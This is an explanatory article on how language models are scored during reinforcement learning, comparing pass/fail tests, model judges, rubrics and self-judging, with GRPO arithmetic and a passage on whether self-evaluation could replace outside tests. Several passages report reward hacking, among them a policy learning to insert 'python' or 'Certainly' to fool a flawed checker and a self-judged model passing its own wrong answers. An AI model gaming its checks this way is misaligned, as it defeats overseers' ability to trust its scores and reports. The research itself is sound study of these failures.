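# Can AI models judge their own work? Model judges and pass/fail tests as training signals

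## How a model's output gets its score in training

A large language model is a program that writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. It first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (pre-training), then to imitate good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

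What the model learns at this stage depends heavily on the source of its scores. A score can come from a mechanical check, such as running a program to see whether it works, or from the judgment of a language model, which is sometimes the model being trained. Researchers disagree about how much self-judging can achieve and whether it could one day replace mechanical checks.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

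Researchers call the model in training the policy, and the number given to its answer the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy receives one reward when its answer is complete and none for individual tokens. The reward for a two-page answer therefore doesn't show which sentences were good.

The policy learns from many attempts at the same question, which differ because language models pick tokens partly by chance. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, for a total of 512 scored answers. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make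 the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep training stable. The updated policy then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

Pass/fail rewards can teach a model a great deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that skipped supervised fine-tuning, was rewarded only for reaching a correct final result and using the required layout. It had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, but its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

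The training update works the same way whatever produced the score, so if the scorer rates a bad answer highly, training makes similar bad answers more common. Raising the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the program being trained earned rewards for collecting items on the course. It circled one small area, picking up the same items, and never finished the race.

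### Where the number comes from

Suppose a user asks for a program that reads a shop's sales records and flags days with unusual revenue, and for a two-page report that explains to the owner how the program decides. The model being trained writes 16 versions, and each needs a reward.

A fixed check can score the program. The developer prepares sales records in which the unusual days are already known, runs each version on them, and gives 1 to a version that flags the right days and 0 to the rest. In mathematics, the developer can compare the final result with a known answer or run a proof through a proof checker. Researchers call such a pass/fail signal a verifiable reward. It involves no opinion about the work and usually costs little to run. The report has no comparable test, because two pages of prose can't be run like a program to see whether a shopkeeper would understand them.

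A separate model judge can score both parts, using the request, the answer and some instructions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges give whole-number scores from 0 to 9, under rules about following instructions precisely, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. The developer can also give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to mark as met or not met. For the sales report, one criterion might be that the text defines "unusual" in plain words. Using a model judge takes more computing than running a unit test (a short piece of code that checks another piece of code). When Liu and colleagues used judges that write out their reasoning before scoring, running the judges took as many machines as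 training the policy. The score is also still a judgment, and a judge that reads the sales program without running it can overlook a bug that one test run would expose.

The remaining source is the policy itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested close to the simplest version of this. A model with two billion parameters answered questions, mostly about itself, and after each answer a follow-up message asked what reward from 0 to 9 it would give. That number became the reward, and the model was given no criteria for choosing it. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order, and the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one began announcing that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and it provides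 little evidence about what careful self-judging could achieve, because the model was so small and had no criteria. It does show how little a self-score without criteria constrains the policy to any particular behaviour.

A developer who wants a steadier standard could freeze a copy of the policy before training starts and use that copy as the judge, so that the judge stays the same while the policy changes.

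Developers can also combine scores from different sources, for instance by testing the sales program and having a judge score the report. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that combined verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. In that work, the combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

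### Three meanings of self-evaluation

People say a model is "checking its own work" in at least three situations. The policy may finish the sales report and then rate it in the same session, with the original instructions and all its drafting still in its input. A developer may instead open a fresh session with the same model and paste in only the finished work. Or the developer may give the work to a different model from the same family (a line of related models in several sizes, such as Llama 3). That model has its own parameters, but it resembles the policy far more than an unrelated model would.

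The same work can get different scores under these arrangements. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and rate the correctness of each fix from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with test results. When the fixes appeared in a new session as if the user had supplied them, working fixes outscored broken ones 99% of the time. That figure fell to 89% when the model rated a fix in the same reply that contained it, and to 92% when it rated the fix one turn later. The drop came from the fix's position in the conversation, and telling the model that it had written the fix did not cause the drop by itself.

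A fresh session does not always help that clearly. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. Song scored the reviews by F1, a percentage that is higher when a review finds more of the planted errors and raises fewer false alarms. Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6% and single same-session reviews 27.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. Only a second review in the same session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. The result for single reviews depends on Song's decision to leave out one same-session run whose records looked unreliable. With that run included, the fresh session's lead would have been statistically significant. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because finding planted errors is a different task from rating a fix.

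Checking tends to help less when the checker resembles the model that wrote the answer, even if the two don't share a conversation. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. Each checker received only the problem and the proposed answer. The researchers measured how much more often the answers a checker accepted were right, compared with all the answers from the model being checked. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Part of this pattern may arise because a strong model's own answers are mostly right already, which leaves less room for improvement. But the gain also shrank as the two models' answers grew more alike, which suggests that they share mistakes.

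Using another developer's model removes some errors but introduces others. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reused the planted errors, one fresh-session review by Claude plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of them, while two fresh-session reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may be due more to GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than to its being a different model.

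An outside test is a check whose result does not depend on the judgment of the model being evaluated or of a similar model. Running the sales program on records with known answers is an outside test, but asking a larger model from the same family is not. A judge from another developer is harder to classify because, as Song cautions, models from different developers may still have similar training data and make related errors.

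### From human preferences to rubrics

The first large-scale scores came indirectly from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then rank the outputs of the resulting models. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives an output a number predicting how much the contractors would prefer it. They then trained the policy, the model that writes the answers, to get higher numbers. The contractors preferred the outputs of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even in this early system, a model scored the policy's answers during training, because the contractors could not read them all.

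Later the same year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with a model's judgements. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, and the team fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team combined these choices, known as AI feedback, with human labels for helpfulness to train the reward model used in reinforcement learning. People still judged the finished assistant, and they preferred it to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

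Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also removed the separate reward model. They argued that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does. They had Llama 2 70B score its own answers and trained it on the results for three rounds. They report that it improved at both following instructions and scoring. The final model beat several well-known systems on AlpacaEval 2.0, though another language model judges the answers on that leaderboard.

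Training for reasoning models shifted toward pass/fail checks. For mathematics, code and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* relied on known answers and test cases. The company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models in training exploit them. Learned reward models did score general requests, such as writing and conversation, which were included only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. Under this scheme, the sales program would be scored by tests and the report by a model trained on another model's judgments.

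Rubrics are meant to give work of the second sort something closer to a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025) had strong models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, starting from a reference answer. A separate judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scored 16 answers per question against the criteria. In this framework, a pass/fail reward is a rubric with one criterion that a machine can check. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the same judge's overall ratings. GPT-4o mini also graded that benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect its scoring biases. The 7% gain on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but better evidence, because those questions have an answer key.

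Training also worked better when the judge's rubrics drew on outside material, such as reference answers. In a smaller HealthBench comparison, policies trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, close to the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Policies trained with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer scored 32.0%.

The debate about self-evaluation involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether models will get better at judging their own work. For example, today's model might notice six in ten of the faults in the sales-report programs it writes, and next year's might notice nine. The second is whether such an improvement would make outside tests unnecessary. That depends on how training, which favours whatever scores well, affects the faults that still go unnoticed, and on whether running the programs would still reveal anything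 that reading them had missed.

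## How a judge's score differs from a pass/fail result as something to learn from

A judge's errors affect the policy only through its scores, so the harm they do depends on how the training update uses those scores. The same error can affect the policy seven times as strongly on one question as on another.

### From reward to advantage

GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, expresses an answer's standing within its group as a number called the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm, gives this rule:

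advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group typically are from their mean. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the further that advantage is from zero, the more strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer.

Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the sales program and two pass the test. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73. Each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58.

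Rare passes count for more. If a share p of the group passes, a passing answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), which grows as p shrinks, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out. One pass in eight earns +2.65, and the seven failures get −0.38 each. (Some software computes the standard deviation by a slightly different convention, which is why *NGRPO* (2025) gives 2.47 and −0.35 for the same group.)

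If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that question. This happens often. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes a training run with groups of 16 answers, in which every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early on and in about 35% at the end. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small model answer 24,998 mathematics questions eight times each. In about 65% of the groups, all eight answers passed or all eight failed.

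### One false pass among eight wrong answers

If all eight sales programs are wrong, a correct test fails them all, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A judge that mistakenly passes one of them gives that program an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes the faulty program more likely, and the group contains no correct program to counteract this.

The same mistake has a smaller effect on an easy question. If six of eight programs are right and the judge passes those six plus one of the wrong ones, each of the seven passing programs gets +0.38. The wrong program that passed receives a seventh of the reinforcement it would have received in the all-wrong group, and the six correct programs are each reinforced by the same amount.

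False fails follow the opposite pattern. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as a policy's accuracy rises, the few answers that still fail get increasingly large negative advantages. If all eight programs are correct and the judge fails one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65, but the other seven correct programs become more likely. On a hard question, a false fail may hide the only correct program in the group. The policy then misses a chance to learn, but the error doesn't push it toward a wrong answer.

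Even a correct pass/fail test can reward faulty reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that a correct answer reached by luck after faulty reasoning earns the same large advantage as one reached by sound reasoning.

### How errors shrink the signal

Let f be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and let n be the false-fail rate, the share of right answers that it fails. A right answer earns 1 with probability 1 − n, so its expected reward is 1 − n. A wrong answer's expected reward is f. The gap between them is

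(1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives the same relation as a single formula: expected reward = f + (1 − f − n) × true reward. Subtracting the group mean removes the first f, because it raises every answer's reward equally. This leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − f − n.

This factor is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a coin flip. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based answer checker had a false-fail rate of 10.4% and no false passes, for a factor of about 0.90. A model judge had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-fail rate of 16.2%, for a factor of about 0.50.

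The sign of the factor, 1 − f − n, determines whether training improves the policy or makes it worse. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this from a simplified model of GRPO, then reports training a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with errors deliberately added to the rewards. Accuracy rose when the factor was positive, and the policy got worse when it was negative. At zero, the simplified model predicts aimless drift. It also predicts that errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, as long as the factor stays positive. But real training runs stop after a set number of steps, and many penalise drift from a reference copy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that with a fixed penalty of this kind, random errors also lower the level at which the policy settles.

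The factor alone treats false passes and false fails as equally bad. They come apart when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is (1 − f − n) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Take a question that the policy answers correctly 5% of the time, and assume a very large group:

| Errors in the reward | Advantage gap between right and wrong answers |
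|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| 10% false fails | 4.3 |
| 10% false passes | 2.6 |

Either error alone reduces 1 − f − n to 0.9, but the false passes do far more damage. Wrong answers are so common on this question that a 10% false-pass rate makes nearly two-thirds of all passes false. On a question that the policy gets right 95% of the time, the last two figures are swapped.

Training experiments show a smaller difference in the same direction. In the Python experiments, with 1 − f − n at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average score was 48.4 with error-free rewards, 47.8 with 10% false fails and 46.8 with 10% false passes. The averages may differ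 by so little because a training set mixes hard and easy questions.

### Random errors and errors the policy can learn to trigger

The calculation so far assumes that f and n are the same for every answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. An error is systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or the answer, such as its notation or a particular word.

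Random errors tend to average out because they favour no particular kind of answer. A faulty program that passes by chance will probably fail the next time. It also matters whether the errors affect single answers or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and reversed 10% of the test results at random. The best validation score was 0.891 when they reversed all the results in a group together, close to the 0.900 of error-free training, and 0.864 when they reversed results answer by answer. They ran the answer-by-answer version only twice, but the arithmetic gives a reason to expect the difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing every result turns eight failures into eight passes, which still gives no answer an advantage, whereas reversing one result gives that answer an advantage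 of +2.65.

Errors in real checkers are rarely independent. Xin found that the mistakes of rule-based answer checkers clustered strongly by question, with a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers. With errors this correlated, eight scores carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Answers to the same question tend to share a notation, so a checker that can't read one way of writing a fraction may reject every answer that uses it. Some of the clustering could also come from the difficulty of the question, which Xin did not separate from the effect of notation.

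A systematic false pass is more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers it. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. In one run, the checker passed any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, because it couldn't run the code. By Gupta and Joshi's account, it ended with 0.6% of sums correct, compared with 85.6% under the error-free checker. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly" instead, the policy put that word in front of ordinary arithmetic and levelled off at 64.3%. By then nearly every answer was passing, so the rewards no longer distinguished right sums from wrong ones.

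Systematic false fails did less harm in the same experiments. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it otherwise would have.

The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted sums slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-directional checker gave fewer false passes at the start, but training with it went worse. How often the policy already produced the trigger, and whether answers containing it tended to be right, mattered more. A trigger that was rare and tended to appear in wrong answers usually faded before the policy could exploit it. Some natural errors are similarly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not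 increase the share of false passes from weak unit tests.

### Quality, bias and noise in a judge's score

Judges that give graded scores make both kinds of error at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias is a systematic preference for some feature, such as length or self-praise. Noise is random variation in its scores. Suppose one sales report deserves a 7 and another a 5, but the judge adds 2.5 points for a closing paragraph that praises the report's own clarity, and only the weaker report has one. Without noise, the scores are 7 and 7.5. If the developer had the judge score each report ten times and averaged the results, there would be less noise, but the weaker report would still score higher.

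GRPO cancels any bias that shifts every score in a group equally. If a harsh judge takes two points off every answer, the group mean also drops by two points and the advantages stay the same. Only a bias that favours some answers in the group over others affects learning.

Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove noise that differs from answer to answer. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that an answer that is truly better than average still gets a positive advantage if the leftover noise doesn't outweigh its true lead over the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small differences. If a judge gives seven reports 7.0 and the eighth 7.1, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed a test, even though the 0.1 difference may be pure noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that questions whose scores hardly differ produce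 disproportionately noisy updates. A pass/fail test with no errors doesn't have this problem, because eight equally wrong programs all get exactly 0.

### Rubric rewards

With a rubric, a formula combines the judge's verdicts on the separate criteria into one reward. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use HealthBench's convention:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

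Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Suppose the rubric for the sales report gives 5 points for defining "unusual" in plain words, 3 for explaining how the program works out a normal day's revenue, and 2 for keeping to two pages. It subtracts 4 for claiming that the program can tell why revenue changed. Report A defines the term and keeps to two pages but makes the false claim, so its reward is (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.3. Report B explains how the program works out a normal day's revenue, keeps to two pages and makes no false claim, so its reward is (3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

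Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant that gives credit for avoiding each fault and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two reports then get 7 ÷ 14 = 0.50 and 9 ÷ 14 = 0.64. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, because for a given rubric one score is a scaled and shifted version of the other, and calculating the advantage removes both the scaling and the shift.

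The weights affect how much a judge's mistake matters. If the judge's only mistake is to credit report A with explaining the normal day's revenue, A rises to 0.6 and overtakes B. If its only mistake is to deny A the 2 points for length, A falls to 0.1 and B stays ahead. Seven of the judge's eight verdicts are correct in both cases, but only the first mistake reverses what the policy learns. This is one reason Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues caution against choosing a judge by its rate of agreement alone. In their medical experiments, a policy trained with GPT oss 20B as the judge scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, even though GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the reference judges. These were stronger models that the team kept out of training and used to measure the results.

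Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges' decisions on single criteria with the majority vote of three reference judges. On medical answers, GPT-5 wrongly credited 4.4% of all criteria and wrongly denied 3.0%. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly denied 1.0%. All five judges they list wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly denied it, and wrongly giving credit is the error that does the most harm on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi find that most model judges also err toward giving credit, while rules that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting. Both patterns have exceptions. One reward model in their survey had a false-pass rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

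### Single scores and pairwise comparisons

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues tried both this and single scores. For the comparisons, they used an answer's win rate against the rest of its group as the reward. With eight reports and a judge that ranks them consistently, the best report wins all seven of its comparisons and the worst wins none, giving them advantages of about +1.53 and −1.53, respectively.

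A comparison can separate two reports that would both have scored 7. It also creates a winner in every group, however bad the group is. The average win rate stays the same throughout training, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. To measure improvement, Liu and colleagues had to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

The main drawback of comparing answers in pairs is the extra compute it takes. Scoring each answer separately takes eight judge calls for a group of eight, while comparing every pair takes 28. For a group of 16, the numbers are 16 and 120, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. GRPO makes this worse because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, developers often run it with far more samples per question than older methods. Liu and colleagues' pairwise training took about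 six times as long as training on single scores with the same hardware.

The choice of judge can change the cost even more. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that grading 1,000 medical answers by rubric costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Opus checked one criterion per call and reasoned at medium length, while Gemma checked up to three per call and reasoned briefly, but most of the difference came from the price per token.

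### What judges add

A judge can give partial credit. Suppose one sales program misreads a single date format and another never opens the file. A strict test gives both 0, but a judge can give the first 6 and the second 1. Tests can offer some partial credit too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, for example, used the share of unit tests passed as the reward. But someone has to write those tests, and a program with one early fault may fail them all.

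Partial credit matters most when every answer fails the strict test. If a judge gives 2 to seven broken programs and 5 to an eighth that has the right method but a small mistake, the eighth gets a GRPO advantage of +2.65 and the policy moves toward the right method. *CoRPO* (2025) points out the risk that a plainly wrong answer can also receive a positive advantage, because GRPO rewards an answer for being less bad than the rest of its group. The judge has to rank failed answers correctly, and false passes do the most harm among these answers.

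Developers can train a model on such groups without a judge. *NGRPO* adds an imaginary answer with a perfect score to each group before computing the advantages, so eight wrong answers all get negative advantages. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the policy the opening of a known solution and lets it finish, which allows it to solve some problems it previously could not. Both methods still need a test or a known answer.

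For work that has neither, such as the two-page report, a judge is the only automatic source of rewards described here. A judge can therefore cover more kinds of work than a test, even if it is no more accurate.

### Whether the check stays fixed

A unit test applies the same rule throughout training, and so does a frozen judge. Their error rates can still change because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment, outside training, in which a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. In the notation above, f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The error rates of rule-based checkers may also change if a policy adopts notation they can't parse. When a policy judges itself with its current parameters, every update changes the judge as well as the answers.

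| Signal | What it covers | Cost for a group of eight | Detail in the reward | Typical errors | Does the check stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail test or known answer | Work with a runnable test or an answer key | Eight runs, usually cheap | Pass or fail | Answer keys reject unusual notation; weak tests miss bugs | The rule does; its error rates can shift |
| Single score from a separate judge | Any text the judge can read | Eight calls | A point on a scale, such as 0 to 9 | Noise, and biases the policy can learn to trigger | Yes if frozen; its error rates can shift |
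| Rubric with a separate judge | Any work for which someone can write criteria | Eight calls or more, depending on criteria per call | Weighted total of yes-or-no verdicts | Undeserved credit, and criteria that leave something out | Yes if judge and rubric stay frozen; error rates can shift |
| Pairwise comparison by a separate judge | Any work the judge can compare | 28 calls | Win rate within the group | Biases, and a winner even when all answers are bad | Yes if frozen, but each win rate depends on the rest of the group |
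| The policy's own score | Anything the policy can write | Eight calls to the policy | Whatever scale the prompt sets | Mistakes that the policy makes both as writer and as judge | No, unless the developer freezes a copy |

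## The case that self-evaluation will make outside tests unnecessary

A model that scores its own answers during training needs no answer key, test suite or second model. But when it judges an answer, it may repeat the mistakes it made in writing it. Some researchers expect this problem to shrink as models improve, and a few of their papers describe models that could eventually train themselves with little outside checking.

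### The argument

The argument starts from the limits of human feedback. People can compare only so many answers, and on hard tasks they may not know which is better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this limits training on human examples or preferences when a task exceeds human expertise. Yuan and colleagues, who had Llama 2 70B score its own answers, go further and say that to become better than humans, "future models require superhuman feedback".

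For much useful work, nobody has written a test. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of designing an M4 bolt, a small standard machine part. A person can easily see whether a bolt meets its specification, but writing a program to check every design rule would take far too long.

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, the model could supply the missing feedback itself. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player might have to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding a solution takes some searching, but confirming that (7 × 3) − 2 = 19 takes two steps of arithmetic. Similarly, a model that often fails to write a good answer may still recognise one, so it can pick out its better answers and learn from them. Researchers call the improvement from this kind of selection the generation-verification gap, and the argument depends heavily on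 how the gap changes as models grow.

The last two premises are about the judge. Judging is a skill, so training should be able to improve it. And a model that both writes and judges may become a better judge as it becomes a better writer, while a frozen judge does not improve. Simonds and colleagues suggest that "as model capabilities advance, their reliability as judges also improves". If that continued long enough, a model would notice everything an outside test could reveal, and the test would add nothing. Yuan and colleagues, however, expect the improvement to level off in practice.

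### Learning without an answer key

Simonds and colleagues tested the first premise by training Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The judge saw each question and final answer, but not the explanation, and replied only "correct" or "incorrect". On Countdown, the trained model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic.

That result depended on the judge's instructions. The researchers tried four versions, and with three of them the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge passed. They needed an outside test, the arithmetic program, to tell which version avoided this, even though the program gave no rewards in the self-judged runs.

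The researchers then had the model write practice problems in integration, solve them and judge the solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, rose by eight percentage points to 43%, against 42% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is between one and two more problems, and the lead over GPT-4o is negligible. The score then levelled off, which the researchers say was probably because the judge was frozen. The experiment also relied on outside information, since the 9,000 practice problems were variants of the exam's own questions and the researchers marked the final answers by hand.

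The gain was larger when GPT-4o judged a stronger version of the seven-billion-parameter model. That version went from 50% to 67% on the same exam, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. This supports the premise that a judge can give useful feedback on problems it often fails to solve, though it isn't self-evaluation, since GPT-4o was judging another model's work.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) tested self-checking in more subjects, with three sizes of Qwen3, a later model family. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and checked each one in three ways. First, it guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. Second, it looked for errors of fact and logic. Third, it judged whether the solution was correct. It ran each check five times, and a solution had to pass all 15 runs. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model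 on the solutions that passed, using the verdicts to choose examples for it to imitate rather than as rewards in reinforcement learning.

| Model size (parameters) | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| 4 billion | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| 8 billion | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

Each figure is the average gain in percentage points on two benchmarks. The paper's abstract gives about twice as much for the middle model because it adds the two gains together. The gains don't grow steadily with model size. Lee and Liang suggest that the smallest model may struggle to write or check good solutions, while the largest may already be able to solve many of the questions. The smallest model's gain in science is less impressive than it looks, because its score on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, rose from 16.7% only to 26.4%, about what random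 guessing would give. Its score on the other science benchmark fell slightly.

The checking itself contributed to the gains, and better self-checking produced a better model, which supports the argument. When Lee and Liang trained the four-billion-parameter model on its own coding solutions without filtering them, it did worse than before training. In mathematics, replacing the three checks with a single question about correctness cut the gain from 8.4 points to 4.9.

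The model had no answer key, no stronger teacher and no way to run code while it built its training data. But the questions came from an existing collection called OpenThoughts, and Lee and Liang used benchmarks with known answers both to choose which version of each trained model to keep and to measure the final results. They also started from versions of Qwen3 that had already been trained in reasoning after pre-training. Some of the models' ability to check solutions may come from that training, so the experiment can't show what self-checking would achieve without it.

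Some methods use no explicit judgment. *Co-RL* (2026) describes one that rewards an answer for matching the policy's most common answer to the same question, and others that reward the policy for being confident. In its experiments, long training with the majority-vote reward ended in collapse. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that some reported gains from confidence rewards may be due to contamination, meaning that the benchmark questions were already in the model's training data.

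### Whether the judge improves too

Yuan and colleagues trained the judge along with the policy. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. A model wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new request, scored each answer three times on a five-point scale, and learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The updated model wrote and judged the next batch of answers.

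The model's scores came to agree more closely with human rankings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before self-judged training, and then 15.4%, 20.4% and 23.0% after successive batches. The last gain was about half the size of the one before, and Yuan and colleagues expected further training to bring no improvement. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

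Besides the human-written examples, this experiment relied on other models. A separate Llama model wrote the new requests, Claude 2 helped choose when to stop training, and GPT-4 picked the winners on AlpacaEval.

Later researchers worked directly on models' judging ability. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had the model evaluate its own judgments as well as its answers, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had it judge mathematical solutions step by step. DeepSeekMath-V2 applied a related idea to mathematical proofs.

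Researchers at Meta have made the most ambitious proposal, which is to use a language model as the reward model for every kind of task, whether or not the answers are easy to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, and *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) gives detailed results. A stronger model first labels a sample of answers from the policy, the model being trained, as correct or incorrect. The judge then learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Once trained, the judge scores the policy's answers.

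Whitehouse and colleagues tried several judges with the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. None of the judges in this comparison saw a reference answer while scoring the policy.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Policy's average score on five mathematics contests |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 56.6% | 38.8% |
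| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 81.1% | 43.4% |

The policy gained 3.6 points from a judge that was right only 56.6% of the time. If half of the answers used to measure its accuracy were correct, the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates make the factor 1 − f − n about 0.13. Because this factor is small but positive, the simplified model of GRPO predicts slow improvement.

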